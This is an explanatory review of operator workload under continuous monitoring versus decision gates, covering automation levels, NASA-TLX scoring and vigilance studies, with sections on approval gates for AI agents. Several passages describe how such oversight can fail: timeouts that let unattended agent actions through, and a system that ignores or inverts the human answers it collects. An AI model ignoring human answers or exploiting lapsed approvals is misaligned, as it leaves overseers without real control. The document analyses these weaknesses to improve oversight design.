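# Mental workload when supervising automated systems: continuous monitoring and decision gates compared

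## Two ways of supervising an automated system, and how to tell them apart

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, observes it and intervenes from time to time, while the system handles the moment-to-moment control. For example, an autopilot holds a heading, a refinery's controllers hold temperatures and flows, and a program renames ten thousand files. Pilots and plant operators have worked this way for decades. The same is now true of crews of unmanned aircraft, drivers of partly automated cars and people who oversee AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps using other software).

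*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans the work before the automation starts, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervening a job needs depends on how well the supervisor planned the work and instructed the machine.

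Three terms describe how supervising an automated system affects a person. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that a task uses. Someone watching a quiet screen may be using a good deal of attention even though their hands are still. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. A plant operator who has it knows that the level in a tank is rising, that the outlet valve has probably stuck, and that the tank will overflow in ten minutes. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform poorly when they take over from a system because they have been observing it passively. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Manzey and colleagues (2008) in which participants who had worked with the highest level of automation in a simulated fault-management task did worse when they had to return to manual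 work.

Supervision comes in two main forms. In continuous monitoring, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, but nothing marks when to do so. At a decision gate, the machine carries out its instructions up to a set point, reports, and waits until a person approves, changes or refuses the next step. Telling the two apart requires a procedure because designers often describe a role as one form when the operator's actual task is the other, and the usual scales for describing automation do not reveal the mistake.

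### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers most often describe such arrangements by level of automation, a rank on a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Its wording has changed in later reprints, and the table below paraphrases the version in Chen and colleagues, who adapted it from a paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000).

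| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Makes every decision and acts on it, whatever the operator does |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the operator asks |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 6 | Announces an action, allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 5 | Proposes an action and carries it out if the operator approves |
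| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and does everything |

Most arguments about human oversight concern levels 5, 6 and 7.

At level 5, the computer works out an action, presents it, and waits for someone to approve it. If the operator refuses or is absent, the computer does not act. An absence therefore causes a delay, which may be serious, but never an unapproved action. Human-factors researchers call this management by consent.

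At level 6, the computer announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects within a limited time, so silence now counts as approval. This is called management by exception, and the time allowed for objecting is the veto window. To stop an action, the operator has to be present, notice the announcement, understand it and decide against the action before the window closes. *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* (Cummings and Bruni, 2009) describes the Patriot antimissile system as working this way. It notifies the operator of a detected target, allows about 15 seconds for a veto, and fires if nobody intervenes. Patriot batteries have accidentally killed three NATO airmen because the operators could not establish within that window that the supposed missiles were friendly aircraft.

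At level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards. The operator cannot prevent the action, only undo it or limit the damage, so the arrangement suits work where mistakes are reversible. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page from a vendor of AI agents, describes something close to this as "supervised autonomy": the agent acts at once, and a reviewer sees its logged decisions within a defined period. The suggested test is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. But the page also advises customers to set this up with a "Checkpoint" command immediately before the agent completes the action, which sounds more like a gate. A customer would have to test the command to know which of the two it produces.

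Continuous monitoring fits this scale badly because the ten levels describe a single decision, from options to a choice to an action. A steering controller makes small corrections many times a second, without proposing them first or giving the driver time to object. The driver can veto the corrections at any time by grabbing the wheel, but they are already happening by then, which puts continuous monitoring somewhere between levels 6 and 7.

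Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with a different weakness of the scale: a single rank cannot show that a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and nothing of another. They divided the work into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A surveillance drone might gather images and pick out vehicles automatically, leave the choice of target entirely to the operator, and then guide the weapon automatically. Only the decision stage has a low level of automation, but the operator still sees only what the earlier stages let through, and so may have very little independent knowledge of the scene.

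### Why a level does not fix the workload

A level specifies who decides. It leaves open how long the person must attend, how often, and to what.

Operators with the same authority can have very different jobs, as two hypothetical consoles at level 5 show. One requests approval four times in an eight-hour shift, and each request takes three minutes to judge, for a total of 12 minutes, or 2.5 percent of the shift. The other sends a request every 20 seconds, and each takes 15 seconds to judge, which fills 75 percent of the shift and leaves gaps too short for anything else. The job can vary as much at level 6. With a 15-second veto window, a person has to stay at the console whenever the system is on, while a two-day window can fit into an ordinary working week.

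The format of the question also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a route planner that could either ask the driver 20 yes-or-no questions in turn or list every combination of answers at the end and let the driver pick one. The two methods are computationally equivalent, but the list would have 2 to the power of 20 entries, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to read.

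Experimental evidence also shows that performance can differ between systems even when the human always makes the final decision. Cummings and Bruni report a study in which 20 US Navy personnel matched Tomahawk missiles to missions on three interfaces. With all three, the human controlled the order and pace of the work and made the final decision. The interfaces differed in how much of the solution the computer produced. Operators did about equally well with plain data tables and with tables plus a search function that they could steer. They did worse with a graphical interface that let them adjust only a few of the search criteria. This result concerns performance, so it bears on workload only indirectly.

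Their remedy is to score three roles separately, each from 2 (the human does it) to −2 (the automation does it). The moderator keeps the process moving, the generator produces candidate solutions, and the decider makes the final choice and can veto it. The Patriot scores −2, −2 and 1. The human has more formal authority than the machine over the final decision, but the machine controls the pace and supplies the only candidate solution.

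Other researchers doubt that levels predict much about operators. David Kaber of North Carolina State University collected the conceptual objections in the lead paper of a special journal issue, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. One objection is that some levels should not be used at all. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observation is frustrating. The scale is still a compact way to state who has authority over an action, which a designer needs to do, but the designer also needs a separate description of the operator's task.

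### Five questions

The following questions supply that description. They apply to one task at a time, because most jobs contain several.

1. Who marks the moment to act? Either the system signals that a decision is due, or the person has to notice it.
2. Does the process wait? What counts is whether the particular action stays blocked until an answer comes. A flashing request beside a process that carries on regardless is not a wait.
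3. What happens on silence? Suppose the operator is asleep, out of the room or busy with another request. Either the action does not happen, or it does.
4. How much time is there? The limit may be a timer in the software or it may lie in the world, as when a tank fills up or a vehicle drives out of view.
5. What evidence is shown? The person may see the raw situation, a summary of it, the machine's conclusion alone, or only the name of the proposed action.

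The answers to the first three questions determine the type of task. If the system signals when a decision is needed and does not act until the person responds, the task is a decision gate. If the system signals but goes ahead when the person does not respond, the task is a veto window. If the person has to notice when to step in while the process keeps running, the task is continuous monitoring. A fourth arrangement, the takeover request, is a signal that a person who was not required to watch must now act.

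The time and evidence available to a supervisor determine whether they can do the task at all, but not whether the task is continuous monitoring or a decision gate. A system that shows only "Proceed?" and allows four seconds to answer is still using a decision gate, but the approvals it collects are worth very little.

The table applies the questions to four cases.

| Task | Who marks the moment | Does the process wait | On silence | Time | Evidence |
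|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver watching lane-keeping automation | The driver | No | The car keeps to its course, right or wrong | Often a second or two | The road and the car's movement |
| Drone operator approving a target | The system, when it identifies a target | The weapon waits; the target does not | No weapon release | While the target stays in view | Sensor image and the computer's identification |
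| Plant operator with alarms | The alarm for foreseen faults, otherwise the operator | No | The process runs on, or an automatic shutdown acts | Seconds to many minutes | Alarms, readings, trends |
| Developer answering an AI agent's prompts | The agent software | Yes | The agent stays paused | Usually open-ended | Name and details of the proposed step |

A driver supervising automated steering is a clear example of continuous monitoring. If a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, it has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the edge of the lane in 1.7 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the drift, conclude that the automation will not correct it, and steer. Because no signal precedes the drift, the driver has to pay attention throughout the drive.

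The drone operator works at a decision gate. The weapon is not released until the operator approves, but the target keeps moving, so an operator who hesitates can end up refusing without meaning to. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with the same division of labour in a piloted aircraft. The computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring measure under this arrangement than under full automation. Only the approval counts as a gate. If the operator must also scan the video for people the software has missed, that second task is continuous monitoring, and the operator has to do it while requests for approval keep arriving.

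Plant operators also have mixed work. If the designers foresaw a fault and fitted an alarm for it, an operator who was free to do other things until the alarm sounded has received a takeover request. For every other fault, the operator has to notice something wrong in the readings. An alarm also does not stop the process. If nobody responds to a rising temperature, for example, it keeps rising until it levels off, trips an automatic shutdown or does damage.

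In the developer's case, what the person controls depends on when the agent pauses. AgentScope's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation of a framework for building AI agents, describes two places for the pause. The first is after the agent's model has chosen which tools to call (tools are other programs or services the agent can run) but before any of them runs. The person sees the tool names and parameters and decides whether to allow the calls, so this pause is a gate. The second is after the tool has run but before the agent plans its next step. The person then has better evidence, because they can see the results, but they can't prevent the call, and the tool may already have deleted a file or sent a message. The tool call itself is therefore at level 7, and the gate only covers whether the agent continues.

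Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, help text for a to-do list application, describes a simple decision gate. When an automation reaches a bulk deletion or another high-impact step, it pauses, shows a short question with a few options, and does nothing more until the user answers. The answers to the first three questions all fit a decision gate, but the user gets little evidence on which to base a decision. The sample question "Delete 12 completed tasks?" gives the number of tasks but not their names.

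Chiodo and colleagues classify systems by how much the person's answer can change, which the five questions don't cover. They treat the human as a source of answers that a program consults, and they count a consultation as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, leaving aside an emergency stop. A person who can only let the machine finish or halt it is doing "trivial monitoring". A person who makes one real choice at the end performs an "endpoint action", and a person whom the machine consults repeatedly, with real consequences, is in "involved interaction". These terms can mislead readers from human factors. A driver who accepts or rejects a single proposed route is doing trivial monitoring in their sense, but by the five questions that driver is at a decision gate, provided the planner waits. An auditor concerned with responsibility will want to use both their classes,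 which describe how much influence the person's answer has, and the five questions, which describe how much attention the task demands.

They also warn that a human role can be a facade, because a machine may ignore the answers it collects or even invert them. To detect this, someone has to answer "no" in a trial run and see what the system does, because the interface will not show it.

### A gate that is really monitoring

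The test should also cover what happens when no one responds, because a single setting can let an action through without a human decision, and the system then no longer works as a gate. Drako, software that adds human approval to the actions of AI agents, sends a risky action to a person and starts a timer. If no one responds in time, the software blocks the action by default, but it can be set to "allow" the action instead. The documentation recommends "allow" only for low-stakes actions where availability matters more than strict oversight, and states that with this setting an unattended agent will proceed if the on-call team is unavailable.

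The two settings can look identical on the screen, where a request appears with a way to approve or refuse it, but they give the operator quite different tasks. Suppose the timer runs for five minutes. Under "reject", an operator who goes to lunch for 40 minutes comes back to a list of blocked actions and an idle agent. Under "allow", the same operator finds that every request from the first 35 minutes has gone through without human review. To prevent that, someone has to check the queue at least every five minutes for as long as the agent runs, even during hours when nothing arrives. Supervision under "allow" is therefore a monitoring job. Notifications make it easier than watching the agent's raw activity, but someone still has to be there.

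The same documentation presents its approval feature as covering the human-oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the grounds that the software shows a human every high-risk action before execution and that humans can reject any of them. With the timeout set to "allow", both statements can be true even when no one is looking at the system. A count of approvals would not reveal this unless the log distinguished a person's approval from an expired timer.

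### Bainbridge's argument

Mistaking a monitoring job for a decision gate matters partly because people are poor at monitoring. The classic argument for this comes from Bainbridge (1983), in a paper mainly about process plants. *Ironies of Automation* argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. The operator then has two kinds of duty, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

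Continuous monitoring fails because people cannot sustain the attention it requires. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People therefore cannot watch for unlikely faults, so an alarm system has to do it for them. But someone then has to notice when the alarm system itself fails, and an operator will not watch it closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

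Monitoring also fails because the operator lacks the knowledge to check the computer's decisions. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. For the same reasons, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what the operator could base that judgement on.

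Monitoring an automated system leaves the operator less prepared to take over from it. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the operator's grasp of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also calls for more skill than average. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need a human to step in.

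Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, and "humanly impossible" is a strong conclusion to draw from vigilance studies. She applies the phrase only to monitoring sources where very little happens, and she grants that operators who deal with frequent alarms all day get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same jobs at the time, observing that automation had been creating more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

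Part of Bainbridge's argument also applies to decision gates, although the argument is usually read as a case against continuous monitoring. A gate addresses the problem of attention, since nobody has to watch a dial for a rare event. It leaves the problem of knowledge, because a person who approves a computed decision has the same trouble checking it as a person who watches the system make one. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She argues that people should supervise the details of a machine's decisions only if the machine uses methods and criteria they can follow and works at a rate they can keep up with, even where that is technically less efficient.

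## How to measure the workload of each arrangement

Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so researchers infer it from people's own ratings, their performance, or physical signs such as heart rate. In *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* (2007), Cain sorts the methods into these groups and warns that they are sensitive to different aspects of workload. Cain describes a flight-simulator experiment in which Walter Wierwille and a colleague made the aircraft harder to control and tried 20 measures. They judged only five suitable for the task, and only three of those changed consistently with the load. A measure that shows no difference between monitoring and decision gates may therefore be insensitive to the kind of load that differs.

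### Ratings and the NASA-TLX

Asking people to rate their own workload is the cheapest method. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), scores workload from 0 to 100 on six scales. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) describes the 16 experiments on which the questionnaire is based, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to supervisory control and aircraft simulation.

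A person fills in the six ratings during a task or straight after it. In the original method, they also choose from each of the 15 pairs of scales the one that matters more to workload as they understand it. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight. Each scale appears in five pairs, so its weight can be anything from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The table shows an invented example.

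| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, looking, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
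| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, stressed or annoyed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66.0. The raw score is the unweighted average of the six ratings, 310 divided by 6, or 51.7. Some researchers also leave out physical demand for work done sitting at a screen, and the other five ratings average 60. The same answers can therefore produce a score of 52, 60 or 66, so anyone comparing two published scores has to check that the researchers calculated them the same way.

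Neither the raw nor the weighted NASA-TLX score is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, of which 29 had compared the two. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". In the weighted version, someone who ranks the six scales consistently will always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether they think the top scale matters slightly more than the others or is the only one that matters. Mental demand can therefore never count for more than a third of the total, even in a job that consists entirely of watching and thinking. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, in *Weight watchers*, warn that the weighting method creates problems that are hard to spot while people are assigning the weights.

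The six separate ratings are more useful than either total for comparing monitoring with gates. A quiet monitoring shift and a crowded approval queue could both score 50, the shift because of effort and frustration and the queue because of time pressure, and they would need different remedies. The performance scale needs care because higher numbers mean worse performance, the opposite of what people expect. An operator who enters 90 to mean "I did very well" raises their workload score by mistake.

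The questionnaire has been in use for almost 40 years, but questions remain about its reliability and how researchers use it. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist from George Mason University, found a test of validity in the original work but no reliability coefficient, which would show how consistent the scores are. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that researchers draw the scales and round the answers in different ways, which may bias results.

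Later evidence shows that the ratings respond to things that ought to change workload. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) pooled 1,160 ratings from anaesthesia and intensive-care staff who had done short patient-monitoring tasks on a computer. Distraction raised the scores. Senior physicians gave ratings about 8 points lower than physicians in training, and displays that turned the readings into an animated picture of the patient lowered scores by about 14 points. But in the vital-sign tasks, participants saw a screen for 3 to 30 seconds and then recalled the patient's condition. These tasks tested quick reading of a display, so the results don't show how people would rate the workload of watching one for two hours.

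### Comparing a score with the benchmarks

A NASA-TLX score of 52 is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. The usual benchmarks come from Grier's 2015 meta-analysis, *How High is High?*, which groups published NASA-TLX scores by type of task. Said and colleagues report its average for 174 monitoring tasks as 52.24, with the middle half scoring between 39.97 and 62.63. For driving a car, they report an average of 41.52, with the middle half between 28.05 and 51.73.

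A designer can use these figures to see whether a score is unusual. If an operator rates a watch at 75, that score is well above the range for most monitoring tasks, and someone should find out why. The figures do not show that monitoring is a quarter more demanding than driving. The two ranges overlap between 40 and 52, so many monitoring tasks scored lower than many driving tasks. The ratings also came from different people after different experiences, and Hart points out that raters adjust their use of the scale to the tasks they have just done. An operator may rate the same hour of monitoring as harder after a rest than after an emergency drill.

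The labels are also very broad. "Monitoring" here includes detecting changes and picking out speech, as well as long watches for rare signals. In *Searching for Street Parking*, the same drivers' ratings averaged 39.0 for an ordinary route and 54.6 for one where they had to look for parking. This difference is larger than the one between Grier's averages for driving and monitoring. Averages can also hide differences between groups of workers. Hertzum reviewed 87 studies of healthcare work and found a mean of 49 for clinicians in real settings, which combined means of 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians.

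Counting events is no substitute for asking operators to rate their workload. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews studies of a test battery in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Across 19 articles, workload ratings averaged 25.3 for the easy version and 62.8 for the hard version. The event rate accounted for 74 percent of the variation in ratings among the hard versions, but only 23 percent among the easy ones. The number of requests reaching a busy gate can therefore probably tell a designer a fair amount about its workload, but the same count is a much poorer guide for a quiet console.

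There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high. In 2006, Hart thought a usable "redline" across different tasks was still a long way off because the ratings are relative. A low score is not necessarily safe either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* that both too little and too much load can harm driving and vigilance.

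### Averages and peaks

Gates usually concentrate the work in short periods, so an hourly average is misleading. Suppose an operator spends ten minutes of each hour judging requests, with a workload of 75, and the other fifty minutes waiting, at 20. The average is (10 × 75 + 50 × 20) ÷ 60, or about 29. A colleague who watches the same process continuously might stay at 50 for the whole hour. The averages make the gates look much easier, but the operator makes every decision during the ten minutes at 75, so if high workload causes mistakes, it will cause them in those decisions. Comparing only the peaks misleads in the other direction, because it ignores the fifty easy minutes that the operator at the gates has and the continuous monitor doesn't.

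Cain reports Wierwille's argument that averaging workload over time is inappropriate and that designers need the momentary values. A single questionnaire at the end of a shift cannot provide these, and seems to capture something like an average of what the person remembers. Averaging also assumes that the step from 20 to 30 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 65 to 75, and Cain finds no conclusive evidence on whether this is true. It is safer to report the average together with the highest rating and the number of minutes spent at each level.

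### Secondary tasks

The second group of measures is based on performance. In ordinary driving, a researcher can record how well the driver keeps to the lane. This does not work when the car steers, because lane-keeping then reflects how well the automation steers. Researchers therefore give the supervisor a small additional task and treat performance on it as a sign of how much mental capacity the main task leaves free.

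In the detection response task, common in driving research, a tone or vibration comes every few seconds at irregular intervals, and the driver presses a button as soon as they notice it. Slower presses and more misses suggest that the main task is taking more of the driver's attention. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, used this task on Dutch motorways with 16 people driving a Tesla. Half owned a Tesla and knew its automation, and half had never used such a system. Each person drove by hand and with the automation on, in both busy and quiet traffic. In each condition, a tone came every 3 to 5 seconds for five minutes.

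The usable data came from 14 drivers, who took an average of 38 milliseconds longer to respond when supervising the automation than when driving by hand. The gap was 64 milliseconds in busy traffic and 13 in quiet traffic, but with so few drivers, this difference between traffic conditions could be due to chance. For comparison, ordinary driving slows responses by 52 milliseconds relative to not driving, according to the standard for the test.

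The effect is small, and many other things also change response times. Talking slowed drivers' responses to the tones by 240 milliseconds, and changing lanes in busy traffic slowed them by about 250. Stapel and colleagues had to mark every tone in the video that coincided with a lane change or a conversation, and then removed those that fell in lane changes or slow traffic. The test also adds to the load it is meant to measure. Drivers rated their mental demand at 32.4 percent before the tones and 36.9 percent after a stretch of responding to them.

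Asking operators to respond to a tone every four seconds creates further difficulties in both arrangements. A long watch is hard because almost nothing happens, so adding regular tones can change the workload being measured. At a gate, an average over the whole session mixes responses made while the operator was judging a request with responses made while waiting for the next one. The researcher needs to record the time of every request and analyse the two periods separately.

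### Physiological measures

Physical signs have a clear advantage for studying people who monitor a system, because a sensor can record continuously without giving them anything to do. Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and reduce heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats. But the heart mostly responds to the body's other needs, and movement, breathing and speech easily mask the effect of mental work. Stapel and colleagues recorded the drivers' heart activity with a sensor on one finger, and changes in grip on the steering wheel disturbed the signal. They found no effect of automation or traffic on heart rate or on two measures of variability, although the ratings and response times had both changed.

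Pupils widen under high mental load but also in dim light, so an operator's pupils will widen when they look from a bright screen to a dark one, even if their mental load hasn't changed. Researchers introduced the Index of Cognitive Activity as a pupil measure that light does not affect, but *A meta-analytic review of the reliability of the Index of Cognitive Activity* (2021) describes the findings on it as contradictory.

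Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Mehta and Parasuraman (2013), in *Neuroergonomics*, report that it has millisecond resolution, that its cost is fairly low, and that wireless caps have made it practical outside the laboratory. Blinks and movements contaminate the signal, but software can remove much of the interference. Analysts either measure the strength of different frequency bands or average the brain's response to many repetitions of the same event. Averaging suits tasks with frequent signals, but a shift with only four approvals would give the analyst very little to average.

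Near-infrared spectroscopy measures changes in blood oxygen in the outer brain. It is portable and tolerates movement better, but blood flow responds too slowly to separate one quick decision from the next. Mehta and Parasuraman stress that all these recordings are correlational. A change in brain activity during a watch does not show that workload caused the change, or that the change caused the operator to miss something. Experimental systems that use EEG readings to shift work between person and machine therefore need to be calibrated for the particular task.

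### Why the measures disagree

Tesla owners rated their workload about 23 points lower on the raw NASA-TLX when they used the automation, while drivers new to it reported almost no change. But response times indicated that supervising the automation took more attention than driving by hand, with no detectable difference between the two groups. Stapel and colleagues conclude that experienced users underestimate how much attention careful monitoring takes.

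Drowsiness is an unlikely cause of the slower responses, because drivers did not report more sleepiness with the automation on, their responses did not get slower over time, and the slowing tended to be greater in busy traffic, where boredom is least likely. Bias in the ratings is harder to rule out. The owners came from a Tesla forum, and some may have used the workload scale to express satisfaction with the car. The result is also limited because each stretch of automated driving lasted only about ten minutes and a safety instructor sat beside the driver, so the study measured people who were supervising as they had been told to.

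Researchers call this kind of contradiction dissociation. Cain cites Yeh and Wickens (1988) and Vidulich (1988) for many cases in which ratings and performance diverged. Vidulich attributes this to people being able to rate only what they are conscious of. Holding several things in mind feels like work, so ratings reflect it well, whereas a well-practised response may take up capacity without the person noticing. Effort is another cause. An operator can try harder as a task gets harder, so that performance stays level while workload rises. An operator who gives up can perform worse while still rating the workload as comfortable.

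In a 2019 article on workload and performance, Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews distinguish dissociations from insensitivities, in which one measure changes and the other does not. The distinction is useful because an insensitivity may only mean that one instrument was too crude to detect a change. In the Tesla study, the heart measures were insensitive, while the owners' ratings and response times dissociated.

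Long watches are especially likely to produce disagreement between workload measures. Hart notes that people doing an apparently undemanding vigilance task can report extremely high workload, which she links to boredom.

At decision gates, all the workload measures can agree and still be misleading. Suppose an operator has stopped reading requests and approves each one by habit. The operator will rate the workload as low, respond quickly to a tone, and have a calm heartbeat. These readings are accurate, but the workload is low because the operator is no longer doing the task. The problem will show only in the mistakes the operator approves, so a study that doesn't measure decision quality can rank the arrangement with the most careless approvals as the best.

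### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment could compare two versions of a simulated water-treatment plant in which software adjusts the chemical doses, one with continuous monitoring and one with a gate before each change. Everything else has to match, including the plant, the displays, the training and the instructions on what counts as a fault. If the gate version also explains each dose more clearly, the experiment tests the explanation as well as the gate.

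A fair test exposes both arrangements to the same two kinds of fault and reports the results for each kind separately. Some faults appear in a proposal, such as a dose ten times too large. Others arise between proposals, such as a valve that sticks ten minutes after an approved change. Testing only faults of the first kind favours decision gates, because each fault arrives with a request to review it, while testing only faults of the second kind favours continuous monitoring.

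The experiment also has to specify what people do between gates. If they rest while the continuous-monitoring group watches, part of the benefit of gates comes from the rest. That benefit counts if the real job would allow the rest. If an employer would fill the gaps with paperwork, the experiment should include the paperwork and count how much of it each group completes. The results should also include the time the plant spends waiting for answers, because a gate can reduce workload by slowing the plant down.

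Sessions should last at least as long as the stretches that people will work without a break. Ten-minute drives reveal little about the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a watch goes on. Participants can answer one spoken question about mental demand at the same fixed times in both arrangements, and again just after a busy period, then fill in the full NASA-TLX at the end. Questions and secondary tasks both interrupt a quiet watch and may make the watcher more alert, so some sessions should run without them. A short practice beforehand on an easy and a hard version of the task gives everyone the same reference points for the scale, which Hart recommends when raters use it differently.

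Workload ratings vary so much between people that each participant should ideally try both arrangements, with half starting on each. This plan doesn't suit tests of failures, because failures are rare in real plants and someone who has experienced one in the first session will be looking for another in the second. Each participant's first failure is therefore the most realistic test, and it gives only one observation per person.

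Studies of detection need many participants when each person meets only one failure. Suppose 30 people work in each arrangement, and 24 notice the failure at the gates against 18 in monitoring. Even a difference this large, 80 percent against 60, is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with groups of that size. The experimenter would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true difference that large. A study of 20 people that reports a clear difference in workload and "no significant difference" in detection has therefore not shown that the two arrangements are equally safe.

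The results should list workload alongside detection, false alarms and the time people took to act. A lower workload is an improvement if detection stays the same, provided the study was large enough for a loss to show. If detection also falls, people may simply be paying less attention.

### Estimating workload by simulation

Studies of this size are expensive, so designers have long wanted to estimate workload before anyone sits at the console. In an early method called VACP, analysts rate each step of a job for its visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demands. A computer model of the job then adds the demands of simultaneous steps and flags any total above a limit. Cain describes the limit as rather arbitrary but considers the method useful for finding where a design might overburden people. Its main weakness was that the simulated operators could not postpone a task or hand it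 over, as real operators do under pressure, which made the predictions unrealistic.

A newer approach uses language models to forecast the NASA-TLX ratings people would give. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' forecasts with ratings from 162 people who wrote emails, shopped on a mock website or solved a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of one task, a version in which the task itself was more complex, and a version with an added nuisance such as badly formatted text. The forecasts came closest to the human ratings when the agent took on a human persona and carried out the task before rating it. The correlation then reached 0.834 in the chatbot task.

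That figure is less impressive than it looks because it compares average ratings across all six scales. An agent would achieve some of the agreement just by knowing that computer work involves little physical demand. The forecast scores could also be far from people's actual ratings. For the basic email task, people's ratings averaged 48 out of 100, while the best method forecast about 10. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by recalibrating the forecasts against the human scores, but a designer would have to collect some human scores first to do this.

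The agents reliably predicted that both harder versions would be harder than the basic one, but they were poor at comparing the two with each other. On the shopping site, people found the added nuisance more tiring than the added complexity, and the agents forecast the opposite under all four prompting methods. Their forecasts did not account for, for instance, shoppers having to move the pointer over each picture to see a product's name. The agents also reversed the order in the email task, although the difference in the human ratings there was small enough to be chance. Two other models reversed the order for the emails too.

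For a decision gate, such a forecast could help a designer check whether a revised approval screen is likely to be harder to use than the current one. Choosing between monitoring and gates means comparing two different sources of workload, and the agents got that kind of comparison wrong. The experiments also did not include a long watch. All three tasks kept people busy until they reached a definite end, and Kuo and colleagues point out that agents do not tire as people do. They present the method as a way to improve designs before human testing, not as a replacement for it.

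## What continuous monitoring costs the operator

Watching automation that seldom fails is harder than it looks, even though the operator may have nothing to do for hours. People who watch for rare signals show the vigilance decrement, meaning that they notice fewer signals or respond more slowly as time goes on. Many also finish the watch tired and irritable.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles.

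In Mackworth's Clock Test (1948), a 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white dial, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, 2022).

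In Mackworth's two-hour clock-watching test, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. People who took a break recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their overall performance, but detection rose sharply when it came. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals then. This warning had no effect. The telephone call may therefore have helped by interrupting the watch, regardless of the message.

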